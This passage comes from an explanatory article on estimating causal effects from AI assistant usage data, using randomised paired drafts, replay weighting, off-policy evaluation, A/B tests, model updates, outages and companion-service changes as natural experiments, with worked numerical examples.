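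Suppose a model can write only two answers to a prompt, a short one with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1. Two independent drafts will differ 18% of the time, and the short one will come first in half of those cases. If the service always shows the first draft, each answer is equally likely to be shown when the drafts differ, even though the model was nine times as likely to write the short one. Weighting these pairs by 0.9 and 0.1 is an easy mistake that would introduce bias. The correction is for services that first settle on two candidates and then choose between them with unequal odds.

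### Short answers as this model writes them

The 10 points are the effect of seeing the short draft instead of the long one, including every other difference between them. For example, the short drafts may also leave out warnings or sound more confident. Athey and colleagues call this a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. It is an average over users, as in any trial, and also over the pairs of answers that this model wrote, so another model's short answers could have a different effect on the same people.

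This is the right quantity for some decisions, such as whether the service should always show the shorter of its two drafts. Doing so would raise acceptance from 60% to 65% in the conversations where the drafts differ, and from 66% to 68% overall. The quantity is less reliable for predicting what would happen if the operator told the model to be brief, because that would also shorten the answers to the 300 prompts for which both drafts were long, and the log has no data on how users would react to short answers to those prompts.

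The estimate also gives more weight to prompts that the model is about equally likely to answer briefly or at length. If it answers a prompt briefly half of the time, two drafts will differ in length in 50% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% if it answers briefly 95% of the time.

Suppose the operator wants to know whether users like brevity itself or the absence of warnings. If every short draft lacks warnings and every long one has them, the 400 users who saw a short answer are the same 400 who saw one without warnings. The same comparison then gives both features an effect of 10 points. More data can't divide that effect between them, because each conversation has only one random choice, between the two drafts. Only pairs that differ in length but match on warnings can separate the two. If 200 of the 800 pairs were like that, they would isolate length from warnings, but with a margin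 of error of about 14 points, and the result would apply only to those 200 conversations.

Apparent differences between users can mislead in a similar way. Suppose short answers have a larger effect among programmers than among other users. Programmers may dislike length more, or their drafts may be longer, so that their choice is between 900 words and 600 while other users' is between 150 and 100. Athey and colleagues recommend comparing pairs with the same average level of the feature (here, length) before concluding that tastes differ.

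Other researchers try to measure the effect of one feature alone. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) contrasts this isolated effect with the natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) defines the isolated effect by comparing texts with and without the feature that match on a list of other features, then averaging over a chosen mix of those other features. This requires overlap. For example, to separate the effect of warnings from that of length, some short answers must contain warnings and some long ones must not. The method also requires "no hidden forms of treatment", meaning the list must include everything that changes how the feature affects people. This is hard to guarantee for text, where tone, order and accuracy can all matter.

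Researchers can also generate text specifically for an experiment. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) had a language model write biographies of politicians with or without a feature such as military experience. They used the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for other features, such as length. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to make one feature stronger or weaker in the text. They found that simple comparisons were still badly biased because the text carried other information along with the feature, so they had to correct for this statistically. Both methods need planned experiments, whereas the micro experiments come from ordinary use.

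### The loan example

Athey and colleagues illustrate their method with a language model that writes pitches asking people to approve a loan on a peer-to-peer lending site. Pitches differ in how concrete they are, how much they tell a story and how strongly they appeal to guilt. The illustration uses a mathematical model instead of real lenders, so that the right answer is known and they can calculate what each method would conclude from unlimited data. Leaving out one term that lets tastes change the effect, the model is

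chance of approval = α + β × concreteness + σ × story + η × taste + ψ × trait

Here, "taste" means a respondent's recorded liking for concrete pitches, and "trait" means something the analyst can't see, such as generosity. A recommender picks the two pitches that best match each respondent, and a fair coin flip determines which one the respondent sees.

Suppose one extra unit of concreteness raises approval by 5 points (β = 5), and one extra unit of taste raises it by 10 points whatever the pitch (η = 10). Suppose also that taste rises by half a unit for each unit of concreteness in the pitches people see, because the recommender matches them. If nothing else varies, a regression of approval on concreteness gives 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 points, twice the true effect. Adding taste to the regression removes this bias. But if the recommender also responds to generosity, perhaps through data the analyst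 lacks, the regression is biased again, and adding recorded variables can't correct it.

The comparison within pairs avoids both problems. Taste and generosity belong to the respondent and are the same for either pitch, so they cancel out of the difference. What remains for each unit of concreteness is

β + σ × (average gap in story / average gap in concreteness)

If concreteness adds 5 points per unit, story adds 10, and the more concrete pitch also has 0.4 more units of story for each unit of concreteness, the estimate is 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 points. This correctly measures the effect of the pitches as written, but it is almost twice the effect of concreteness alone.

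Recommender systems have stored unseen items for years, usually as "negative examples" to train models of what people like. Athey and colleagues show that this practice can lead to wrong conclusions about causes. If an analyst keeps only the loans that people approved and compares each pitch with its unseen partner, the result is biased even when a fair coin decides which pitch is shown, because the pitch itself affects approval. Drawing negative examples from the whole catalogue and assuming that nobody would have approved them is worse, because the comparison then partly measures which pitches the recommender tends to show.

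### Three ways to get the missing half

Athey and colleagues describe three kinds of data that can support their method.

| Data | What the operator needs | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged probabilities | The odds of choosing each of two candidates | Changes to the logging software | The recorded odds are not the ones that decided what users saw |
| Stored alternatives | At least one extra draft for each prompt | Twice as many model calls, with one extra draft | The extra draft came from a different process |
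| Replay | The saved prompt and the original model | Perhaps 5 to 50 model calls per conversation | The model, prompt or settings have changed |

Probabilities are easiest to log where software already calculates them, as some ranking systems do. Many providers can also return the probability of each token in an answer, though Athey and colleagues note that not all do.

Storing one alternative draft is the simplest option for a chatbot. The operator can generate the extra drafts later, in cheap batches and only for a sample of conversations, so users don't have to wait. Both drafts must come from the same random process. If a service always shows its highest-scoring draft and stores the runner-up, the choice between them isn't random, and the log can't serve as an experiment.

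Replay means running the saved prompt again to estimate how likely the model was to give the kind of answer it gave. The simplest method is to run it ten times and use the share of short answers as the probability of a short answer. Because the analyst then has to divide by this estimate, equal errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the true probability is 0.5, the correct weight is 2, but estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 give weights of 2.5 and 1.67, which average 2.08.

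Athey and colleagues remove this bias by repeating the prompt until a fixed number of answers match the kind the user saw. If the user saw a long answer, for example, the analyst might repeat the prompt until the model has written five long answers. If this takes 20 runs, the weight is 20/5 = 4. In general, if T is the number of runs needed for r matches, the average of T/r is exactly 1/P. They suggest an r of five to ten, which loses little precision. The analyst should also drop conversations where one kind of answer is very unlikely. At a probability of 1%, five matches would take about 500 runs, and a single conversation could dominate the result.

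Replay fails if the system has changed since the conversation. Suppose the 80% and 20% in the table of easy and hard questions were the model's own chances of writing a short answer, and an update then changed both to 50%. An analyst who replays the prompts on the new version will give every answer a weight of 2 and get the confounded gap of 28 points again. A change in the operator's hidden instructions or in the randomness setting could cause the same error.

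A simple test is to compare the replays with the answers users saw. Among conversations where 70% of the replays are short, about 70% of those answers should also be short. A clear mismatch means that the replays don't reproduce the original process. Replaying also requires the original model. Providers have kept most older models available for some time but have withdrawn others, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. The operator must also keep users' prompts, which creates a privacy risk.

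### Why the probability of a whole answer is little help

Companies used randomness in their own systems long before chatbots. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's Bing search engine placed advertisements. Testing a change on live users took a couple of months, so the researchers wanted to predict its effect from existing logs. Simple comparisons were unreliable. People clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the top one had a high predicted click rate, and on 6.2% of other pages. But when the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, pages with a high-rated top advertisement had the lower click rate in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likely reason is that people who are shopping click more on every advertisement. The researchers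 therefore added random noise, with known probabilities, to the scores that decided where advertisements appeared.

Estimating how a different system would have performed from the logs of the current one is known as off-policy evaluation. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe the standard method, inverse propensity weighting. The operator logs the probability of each item it shows (its propensity), and the analyst calculates

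value of new system = average of Y × (new system's probability of the item / old system's probability)

Suppose the old system showed advertisement A 900 times and got 45 clicks, and showed B 100 times and got 10 clicks. A new system would show each half of the time. To estimate its click rate, we count each click on A as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 clicks and each click on B as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The total is 25 + 50 = 75 clicks per 1,000, or 7.5%. This is correct because an even split averages A's 5% click rate and B's 10%.

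The method has two weaknesses even for advertisements. If the old system almost never showed an item, one click on it can get an enormous weight. Analysts often cap the weights, but Swaminathan and Joachims point out that a lower cap makes the estimate more biased. And if the old system never showed an item, analysts can't learn from its logs how people would have reacted to it, however much data they have.

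Both weaknesses are far worse for text, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If a new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is 0.00004. A few answers then decide the whole estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), on the training of language models, measures this by the effective sample size:

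(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the 100 answers provide little more information than a single answer would.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that this works badly in practice. They compared five versions of an AI system on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and treated GPT-5's ratings as correct. The effective sample size fell below 1% of the actual sample size. Even for a copy of the model that had produced the log, where every weight should have been 1, it was only 26%, because the recalculated probabilities were unreliable.

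Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, which is about chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage. For systems that clearly differed from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the new system would typically write, and reweighting can't supply the missing kinds of answer. Generating new answers and scoring them with a second model, calibrated on a small set of GPT-5's ratings, ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Both methods were judged by their agreement with GPT-5, so these results don't show how well either predicts real users' reactions.

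One way around the problem is to compare answers by meaning. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with a language model's ratings of the new system's answers, then correct them using human ratings of the old system's answers:

average model rating of new answers + Σ weight × (human rating − model rating of old answer)

An old answer gets more weight if many new answers have a similar meaning. This weighting was more accurate than earlier methods in the paper's experiments, and it doesn't require the probability of any text. It assumes that the rating model makes similar mistakes on answers with similar meanings.

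Another way is to use broader categories. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* treats each reply as a choice of tool and a choice of style, and estimates the probability of each from the user's details and the conversation. A style may have a probability of 30%, while the exact text of a reply has a probability of almost zero. But these estimates are right only if the recorded details include everything that influenced both the choice of style and the user's reaction. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) adds that the usual methods also fail when users choose their own model.

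Athey and colleagues also avoid using the probability of a whole text, since they need only the odds between two answers or two kinds of answer. They can therefore answer only a narrower question. Their method shows whether users react better to this model's short answers than to its long ones, but it can't predict how users would react to a new model that writes in a way this one never did.

### Company tests as instruments

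Technology companies also run thousands of A/B tests a year, randomly assigning users to different versions of a product. Athey and colleagues point out that a test of one change can serve as an instrument for a feature it affects. Suppose a company tests adding a request for a friendlier tone to its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). The share of friendly answers rises from 40% to 60%, and the acceptance rate rises by 1 percentage point. If the new prompt affects users only through friendliness, making an answer friendly raises its chance of being accepted by 1/0.2 = 5 percentage points.

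But suppose the new prompt also makes answers 10 words longer. A second test could separate the effects of the two features if it changes them in different proportions. Say it raises the share of friendly answers by 10 percentage points, makes answers 10 words shorter and raises acceptance by 1.4 points. If the effects simply add up, the only values that fit both tests are a gain of 8 points for a friendly answer and a loss of 0.6 points for every 10 extra words. The first test alone understated the effect of friendliness because the extra length offset part of it. This works only if neither test changed a third feature that users care about.

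*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (2017) extends this approach to large collections of tests. Most tests hardly change any given feature, and dividing by a tiny change magnifies chance differences between the groups. Regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise, is meant to limit this problem. Few people outside the companies can use the method because academic researchers rarely get the data.

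A/B tests are also better suited to studying goals that users pursue over many steps. Random variation in a model's answers changes what the user has to work with, but the user can't predict it, and it doesn't change the odds that the next request will succeed. It therefore can't provide the second set of conditions that inverse reinforcement learning needs. An A/B test can provide them by making revisions succeed more often for one group of users over several weeks, if those users notice the improvement.

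## What do model updates and outages reveal?

Companies can test a new model on a random group of users, but most updates eventually reach everyone at once. An update can make revisions succeed more often, as in the earlier example of the clumsy letter, and an outage makes the assistant unavailable. Both have a date, so the simplest analysis compares what users did before and after it.

### Before and after a launch

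Economists call this comparison an event study. The analyst fits a trend to the weeks before the event, extends it past the event, and treats the gap between the extended trend and actual use as the effect. Regression discontinuity in time narrows the comparison to the days on either side of the event. It assumes that everything else affecting use changes smoothly across the date, so only the event can explain a sudden jump.

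A global launch breaks this assumption. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages a week, and an update doesn't change how they use the assistant. News coverage of the launch brings in 500 newcomers who each send 5 messages a week. Total messages rise by 12.5%, from 20,000 to 22,500, while the average per user falls by 25%, from 20 to 15. An analyst could wrongly conclude from the total that the update increased use, or from the average that it reduced use.

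Following only the original 1,000 people excludes newcomers, but publicity may still lead existing users to try the new model out of curiosity. Curiosity is probably strongest in the first days, so a narrower window around the launch makes this problem worse. A narrow window does reduce the effect of slow seasonal changes, but it doesn't help if the launch falls in the week that students return to university.

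The usual remedy is a differences-in-differences comparison with a group that the event did not affect. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with four other question-and-answer sites before and after the release of ChatGPT. Those sites could not serve as a comparison group for differences between programming languages within Stack Overflow, so the paper studied these with an event study that included a linear trend and seasonal effects.

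Analysts can also find a comparison group when people adopt a tool on different dates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a matched event study of more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. The 180% increase in code changes corresponded to a 50% increase in the number of projects. But developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may adopt one because they are about to start a large project.

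Neither remedy is available when a company replaces a model for everyone on the same day. The company could keep some users on the old version, but companies seldom do this for long, because maintaining an old model is expensive and those users miss out on a better product (Tribbia, 2026, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*).

### Coders and writers under the same update

Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes comparing users of the same version who do different kinds of work. An update rarely improves every skill equally, so a programmer and a novelist experience different changes in quality. For each user i, the method calculates

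exposure = Σ_c w_ic × q_c

where w_ic is the share of the user's work that falls in task category c, and q_c is the quality score of the current version in that category. Economists call this a shift-share design. They often use it to study towns, with each town's mix of industries as the shares and the national growth of each industry as the shifts.

The analyst fixes the shares at their values from the weeks before the update. With current shares, if a user started coding more because the model had become better at code, the quality that user appeared to receive would rise partly because of their own change in usage.

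Tribbia tested the method on simulated users. Over the simulated updates, the quality score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. A user who spends 80% of their time on code and 20% on writing therefore starts with an exposure of 0.8 × 3.50 + 0.2 × 2.79 = 3.36. The table compares this user with one with the opposite mix.

| | Exposure before | Exposure after | Gain |
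|---|---|---|---|
| Coder (80% code, 20% writing) | 3.36 | 4.28 | 0.92 |
| Writer (20% code, 80% writing) | 2.93 | 3.90 | 0.97 |
| Coder's lead | 0.43 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

The method then subtracts the average exposure of everyone on the same version and adds a separate effect for each version. The version effect captures publicity that raises everyone's use equally, leaving the difference between coders and writers.

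The simulation covered 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions. Tribbia set the true effect of quality on active days at 1.0 log-odds per point of quality and checked how much of that effect each method recovered from a sample of 2,000 users.

| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Fixed shares with version effects (three variants) | 81–88% |
| The same, corrected for error in the shares | 102% |
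| Comparison of changes in each user's activity | 78% |
| No version effects | 63% |
| Current shares instead of fixed ones | 62% |

The main method underestimates the effect because a few weeks of use are a noisy measure of what someone normally does, and this noise pulls the estimate towards zero. The method recovered 87% of the effect with seven weeks of earlier use and 79% with three. To correct for this, Tribbia correlated users' shares in one period with their shares in later ones. The average correlation was 0.861, and dividing the estimate of 0.876 by it gives 1.017, with a 95% range from 0.915 to 1.109.

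The correction made some estimates worse. For session length, the uncorrected estimate was 0.396, close to the true value of 0.4, and the correction raised it to 0.459. The estimated effect on the chance of leaving the service was 36% too large before the correction and 58% too large after it. Tribbia could see these errors because the simulation had a known answer, but an analyst working with real logs would have to decide whether to apply the correction without one.

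### Quality or the kind of work?

Synthetic data can show that a method works when its assumptions hold. The critical assumption here is that coders and writers would use the assistant equally often if quality and the users' recorded characteristics were the same.

The table of exposures shows why this assumption is demanding. The writer's quality improved slightly more than the coder's, but the coder's exposure is higher both before and after the update because the method uses the level of quality, not the gain. Suppose quality has no effect on anyone, and coders are more active because their jobs involve the assistant every day, which adds 0.3 to their log-odds of being active. After the update, coders' quality is 0.38 points higher than writers', so the method would attribute the difference in activity to quality and estimate an effect of 0.3 / 0.38 = 0.8 per point.

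Tribbia recognises that engineers' and writers' engagement may follow different trends, and adjusts for subscription type and earlier engagement. Adjusting for earlier engagement helps, but it also removes much of the effect the analyst is looking for if users were already on the old version during that earlier period. The coder's lead in quality was about as large before the update as after it, so earlier engagement already reflects most of the lead's effect.

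Tribbia's checks can't rule out this problem. One check shuffled the exposures among users and correctly found no effect, but shuffling breaks exposure's link to the kind of work as well as its link to quality. Another check gave users the scores of the next version, which they had not yet tried, and still found a strong effect, because exposure to the next version had a correlation of 0.97 with exposure to the current one. Tribbia attributes this to the simulation, in which every skill improved with every update. The correlation also suggests that the measure mostly identifies who does which kind of work.

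A safer comparison would relate the gain in quality to the change in each person's use, which cancels out any permanent difference between coders and writers. With these scores, however, the estimate would be very sensitive to small unrelated changes. The two gains differ by only 0.04, so if coders' log-odds of being active rose by 0.02 for an unrelated reason, the estimate would be about −0.5, wrongly suggesting that better answers drive people away. An update that raised the coding score by 0.91 and left writing unchanged would be far more useful, because the gains would then differ by 0.55. Even so, news coverage of such an update would probably focus on coding and attract coders in particular, and the version effect would not account for that.

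Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, applied a related idea to real browsing records from US home devices between 2021 and 2024. They measured each household's exposure to ChatGPT from its browsing before the launch and used this exposure as an instrument for adoption. Adoption substantially increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive online tasks. Because nobody had ChatGPT before the launch, an analyst can check whether households with high and low exposure were already diverging. Tribbia's design does not allow this check because coders in the simulation had better quality than writers under every version. The results would still be misleading if the more exposed households were going to change their habits anyway, for example as people returned to offices after the pandemic.

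### Studying only the people who switched

When a company adds a new model and keeps the old one available, users choose whether to switch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, but OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 gave shorter answers. To find the net effect on customers' bills, *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) examines OpenRouter customers whose most-used model was GPT-5.4 before the launch and GPT-5.5 afterwards. OpenRouter calls this group a switcher cohort.

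The typical answer became 19% to 34% shorter for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens and 52% longer for prompts between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. The cost per million tokens rose 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length.

Comparing the same customers across the two periods removes differences between people who always preferred one model or the other, but their work may have changed. The first period ran from Tuesday 21 to Thursday 23 April and the second from Saturday 25 to Tuesday 28 April, so only the second included a weekend. Customers may also have moved to GPT-5.5 because they had a harder task.

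The cohort leaves out everyone who stayed with GPT-5.4, tried GPT-5.5 and went back, or moved to another company's model. Suppose the new model would raise costs by 50% for half of the customers and by 100% for the other half. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second switch, the average increase among switchers is (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.8 = 62.5%, compared with 75% if everyone had switched. The cohort understates the increase because most customers facing the larger one didn't switch.

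This matters more for inferring what users want than for estimating bills. The customers who stayed with GPT-5.4 could have switched too, and their choice suggests that the improvement was not worth the extra cost or the trouble of switching. Summerville does not report how many stayed. To measure preferences, an analyst would follow every customer whose main model was GPT-5.4 before the launch, whatever they did next.

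The method is better suited to studying changes to a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer treats the same text the same way whoever sends it, so it matters less which customers are in the sample. OpenRouter first used the method when Anthropic replaced the tokenizer between two versions of its Opus model. OpenRouter's analysis, *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, compared Anthropic's token counts with OpenRouter's own and found that the new version counted 32% to 45% more tokens.

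### Which outages are natural experiments?

Users don't choose whether an outage affects them, so outages avoid the problem with switchers. But an outage is a natural experiment only if its cause is unrelated to what users were trying to do.

On 14 July 2026, some people could not load ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. According to OpenAI (2026), a change to web traffic routing had overloaded a small part of its capacity, and the service recovered when engineers reversed the change. Users' goals did not cause the mistake, so people who tried to use ChatGPT at 5 p.m. that Tuesday were probably similar to those who tried at 5 p.m. on other Tuesdays. An outage nine days later, which OpenAI (2026) traced to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, is another good candidate for the same comparison.

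Other outages happen because many people want to use the service at once. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports 51 such days for four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them, clustered around surges in demand, model releases and periods of instability as use of its coding tools grew. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) adds that ChatGPT's largest spikes often followed model updates or demand surges. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes a failure that occurred as more people were choosing Claude over ChatGPT.

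Suppose that students post 100 questions an hour on a homework forum on a normal evening and 150 on the evening before an exam, and that losing their assistant makes them post 10% more. If a configuration error causes an outage on a normal evening, posts rise from 100 to 110 an hour, and the analyst correctly estimates a 10% increase. If exam traffic overloads the assistant and causes the outage, the forum gets 165 posts an hour, and an analyst who compares that with a normal evening would estimate a 65% increase.

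Many outages result from both a technical fault and heavy traffic. On 20 April 2026, a temporary fault overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. OpenAI (2026) explains that the system had too little spare capacity and that automatic retries made the overload worse. The same fault might have gone unnoticed at a quieter time. Even an outage caused only by a configuration error is more likely during engineers' working hours and does more damage when traffic is heavy. Analysts should therefore compare usage during an outage with usage at the same hour and weekday in other weeks, and avoid outages close to a launch.

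### A registry of outages

To make these distinctions, researchers need to know when each outage happened and why. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) collects 8,189 reports from companies' status pages, engineers' accounts, web archives, outage trackers, news stories and developer forums, covering 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Many were duplicates. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi assistant, opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage on 10 July 2026. Merging the duplicates left 5,868 incidents, of which 709 lasted between one and 24 hours and affected developers using models from 17 AI companies.

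The registry is much more informative about the timing of incidents than their causes, because 95% of the companies' reports don't state a cause. Among the incidents in the narrower group with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider, 20% from a new deployment or configuration change, and 19% from too much demand. So for most outages, an analyst can't tell whether the cause was a routing mistake or a surge in users.

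Wu used the registry to study people who run automatic trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Such a program might buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another. The blockchain records both new programs and the trades of existing ones, so Wu could separate writing software from running it. The table shows how an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI changed the number of blockchain addresses that released a new trading program, where 1 is the usual rate.

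| Day | Addresses releasing a program | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Outage day | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Wu suggests that the outage delays programs in final testing immediately and those at an earlier stage two days later, with some of the delayed work appearing on the third day. About 15% fewer addresses released a program over the four days, though the range is from almost zero to 31%.

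Existing programs kept trading, and the number of arbitrage trades across all outage hours was 0.99 times its usual level (range 0.96 to 1.02). The same operators released other kinds of contract at nearly the normal rate, so a holiday or a problem with the blockchain is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for cloud provider failures on the same day made almost no difference. The blockchain doesn't show who uses AI or who switched to a rival during an outage, so the estimates average over users and non-users.

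One result shows how outage studies can mislead. Liquidations, in which traders repay part of someone's risky loan in exchange for discounted collateral, fell to about a quarter of their usual number during outages. Wu had excluded comparison periods that overlapped with another incident at the AI provider or a public cloud failure. But liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in one set of comparisons they were already low before the outages began. Wu treats the fall as unexplained. A researcher who looked only at liquidations might have concluded that these traders can't operate without AI.

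### What people do when an assistant is down

An assistant's own log is least useful during an outage, because it doesn't record what people who can't sign in wanted or what they did instead. Most outage studies therefore use records kept elsewhere.

Several of these records come from financial markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. According to Cheng's university, SMU in Singapore, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during the outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined small investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that their volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

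A 6% fall in trading does not show how much any one investor depends on ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users normally accounted for a tenth of all trading, they must have cut their own trading by 60%, but if they accounted for half, they cut it by only 12%. Market data alone can't distinguish these cases, and some of the missing trades may have taken place later in the day.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used outages as an instrument for how much students relied on ChatGPT for each question in a course. It counted the seconds of outage between each student's first and last submission for each question. Students who take longer are more likely to run into an outage, so the paper adjusted for time taken. This adjustment is hard to get right because an outage can itself make a student take longer.

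People who have used an assistant for long enough may keep some of its benefits during an outage. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace during outages. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant, so looking only at these outages would underestimate how much it had helped.

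A government ban lasts longer than an outage and affects only one country. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). The fall was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, as we would expect if losing ChatGPT caused it. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the same ban to study software developers.

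People's losses in an outage depend on their alternatives as well as on the assistant. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to a user, an answer from a rival assistant is worth 8, doing the job by hand is worth 4, and each hour of delay reduces the answer's value by 1. In a one-hour outage, she waits and loses 1. In a day-long outage, she uses the rival and loses 2. If the rival is also down all day, she does the job by hand and loses 6, which is still less than the full 10 the answer is worth to her.

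Simultaneous outages at several companies can therefore be especially informative. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours on 3 September 2026. Many people lost their usual substitute too. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but nobody has established whether the failures had a common cause. If people leaving one failed service overload the next, the second outage is related to what users want.

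### When a companion changes

Some people use an assistant for company and may find a rival a poor substitute. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 changes to 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026 that interrupted people's relationships with an AI. In 11 cases, a service, character or model disappeared. In others, it stayed but behaved differently. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play, and Chai ran an experiment that hid conversations older than 14 days.

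Do and colleagues studied 19 of these events using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the services, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. Software estimated the daily share of posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the language of grief. The event study used r/movies as a control for the general mood on Reddit, r/mentalhealth for events that affect mental health more widely, and r/alexa for talk about an assistant that few people treat as a companion.

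When a change occurred, the odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% on average, the odds of it expressing anxiety by 10.1%, and stress by 5.8%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 1.11% would have done so afterwards. The 95% range for the increase in suicidal thoughts includes zero. The 19 changes happened on different dates, so an unrelated news event is less likely to explain the increases than it would be for a single launch.

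Comparing the events gives more evidence of what users valued. Some changes removed or restricted something that supported the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. These changes multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 and of loneliness by a further 1.35, compared with other changes. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. The reactions therefore seem to reflect attachment to a particular companion, not just the loss of someone to chat with. However, there were only 19 events, so a few of them could determine the result of each comparison.

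The study probably overstates how strongly people react to a typical change, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was evidence that it had upset people. The share of distressed posts can also rise without anyone feeling worse. If 10 posts in 1,000 express distress, and the people who write them start posting twice as often, the share nearly doubles. Software trained on a forum about suicide may also misclassify a post saying that an update has killed the user's companion. Do and colleagues describe their results as changes in what a community expresses, not in its members' mental health.

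### Short-run dependence and long-run wants

Outages and sudden changes show, before people have had time to adjust, how much they rely on an assistant. That reliance can grow without the assistant becoming more valuable. Suppose the user with a rival assistant, from the earlier example, gets out of practice, so the value of doing the job by hand falls from 4 to 2. If both assistants fail for a day, she now loses 8 instead of 6, although an answer is still worth 10.

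Diaries can record what people do when a model is unavailable. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* to study knowledge workers who went without language models. People may also react differently to a long absence than to a short one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Some gave up AI for two weeks and the others for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, although 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks. The paper suggests that even practical use may displace contact with other people.

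This is consistent with the distress in the companion communities, since few of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for company and all of them had agreed to stop. It shows that a person can miss an assistant in the first hour and still be better off in some respects after two weeks without it. An outage study would capture only the initial reaction.

Long experiments have their own selection problem. Participants in the deactivation study had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who value it most. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had the same problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. It considers its new results unreliable and probably too low because so many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. Outages also affect developers who would refuse to join such an experiment, but they usually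 end within hours.

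## How do self-selected models and voluntary feedback mislead?

Ordinary logs also have selection problems, because users decide which model to use, whether to rate an answer and when to leave. Suppose a service has 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and most experts choose model A and most novices choose model B. Both groups accept A's answers 5 percentage points more often than B's, but experts accept either model's answers less often than novices do.

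| | A's answers accepted | B's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 480 of 800 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Novices | 170 of 200 (85%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| All users | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

B is 10 points ahead in the bottom row, although it is the worse model for both groups. Users would accept 72.5% of A's answers if everyone used A, and 67.5% of B's if everyone used B. The earlier comparison of short and long answers reversed in the same way, but the confounder there was the difficulty of the question, which an analyst can try to judge from the text. A user's expertise, patience and taste may not show in a prompt. Self-selection can also inflate a model's ratings. If people who like terse prose pick a terse model, they will rate it higher than everyone else would.

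### A small experiment and a replay
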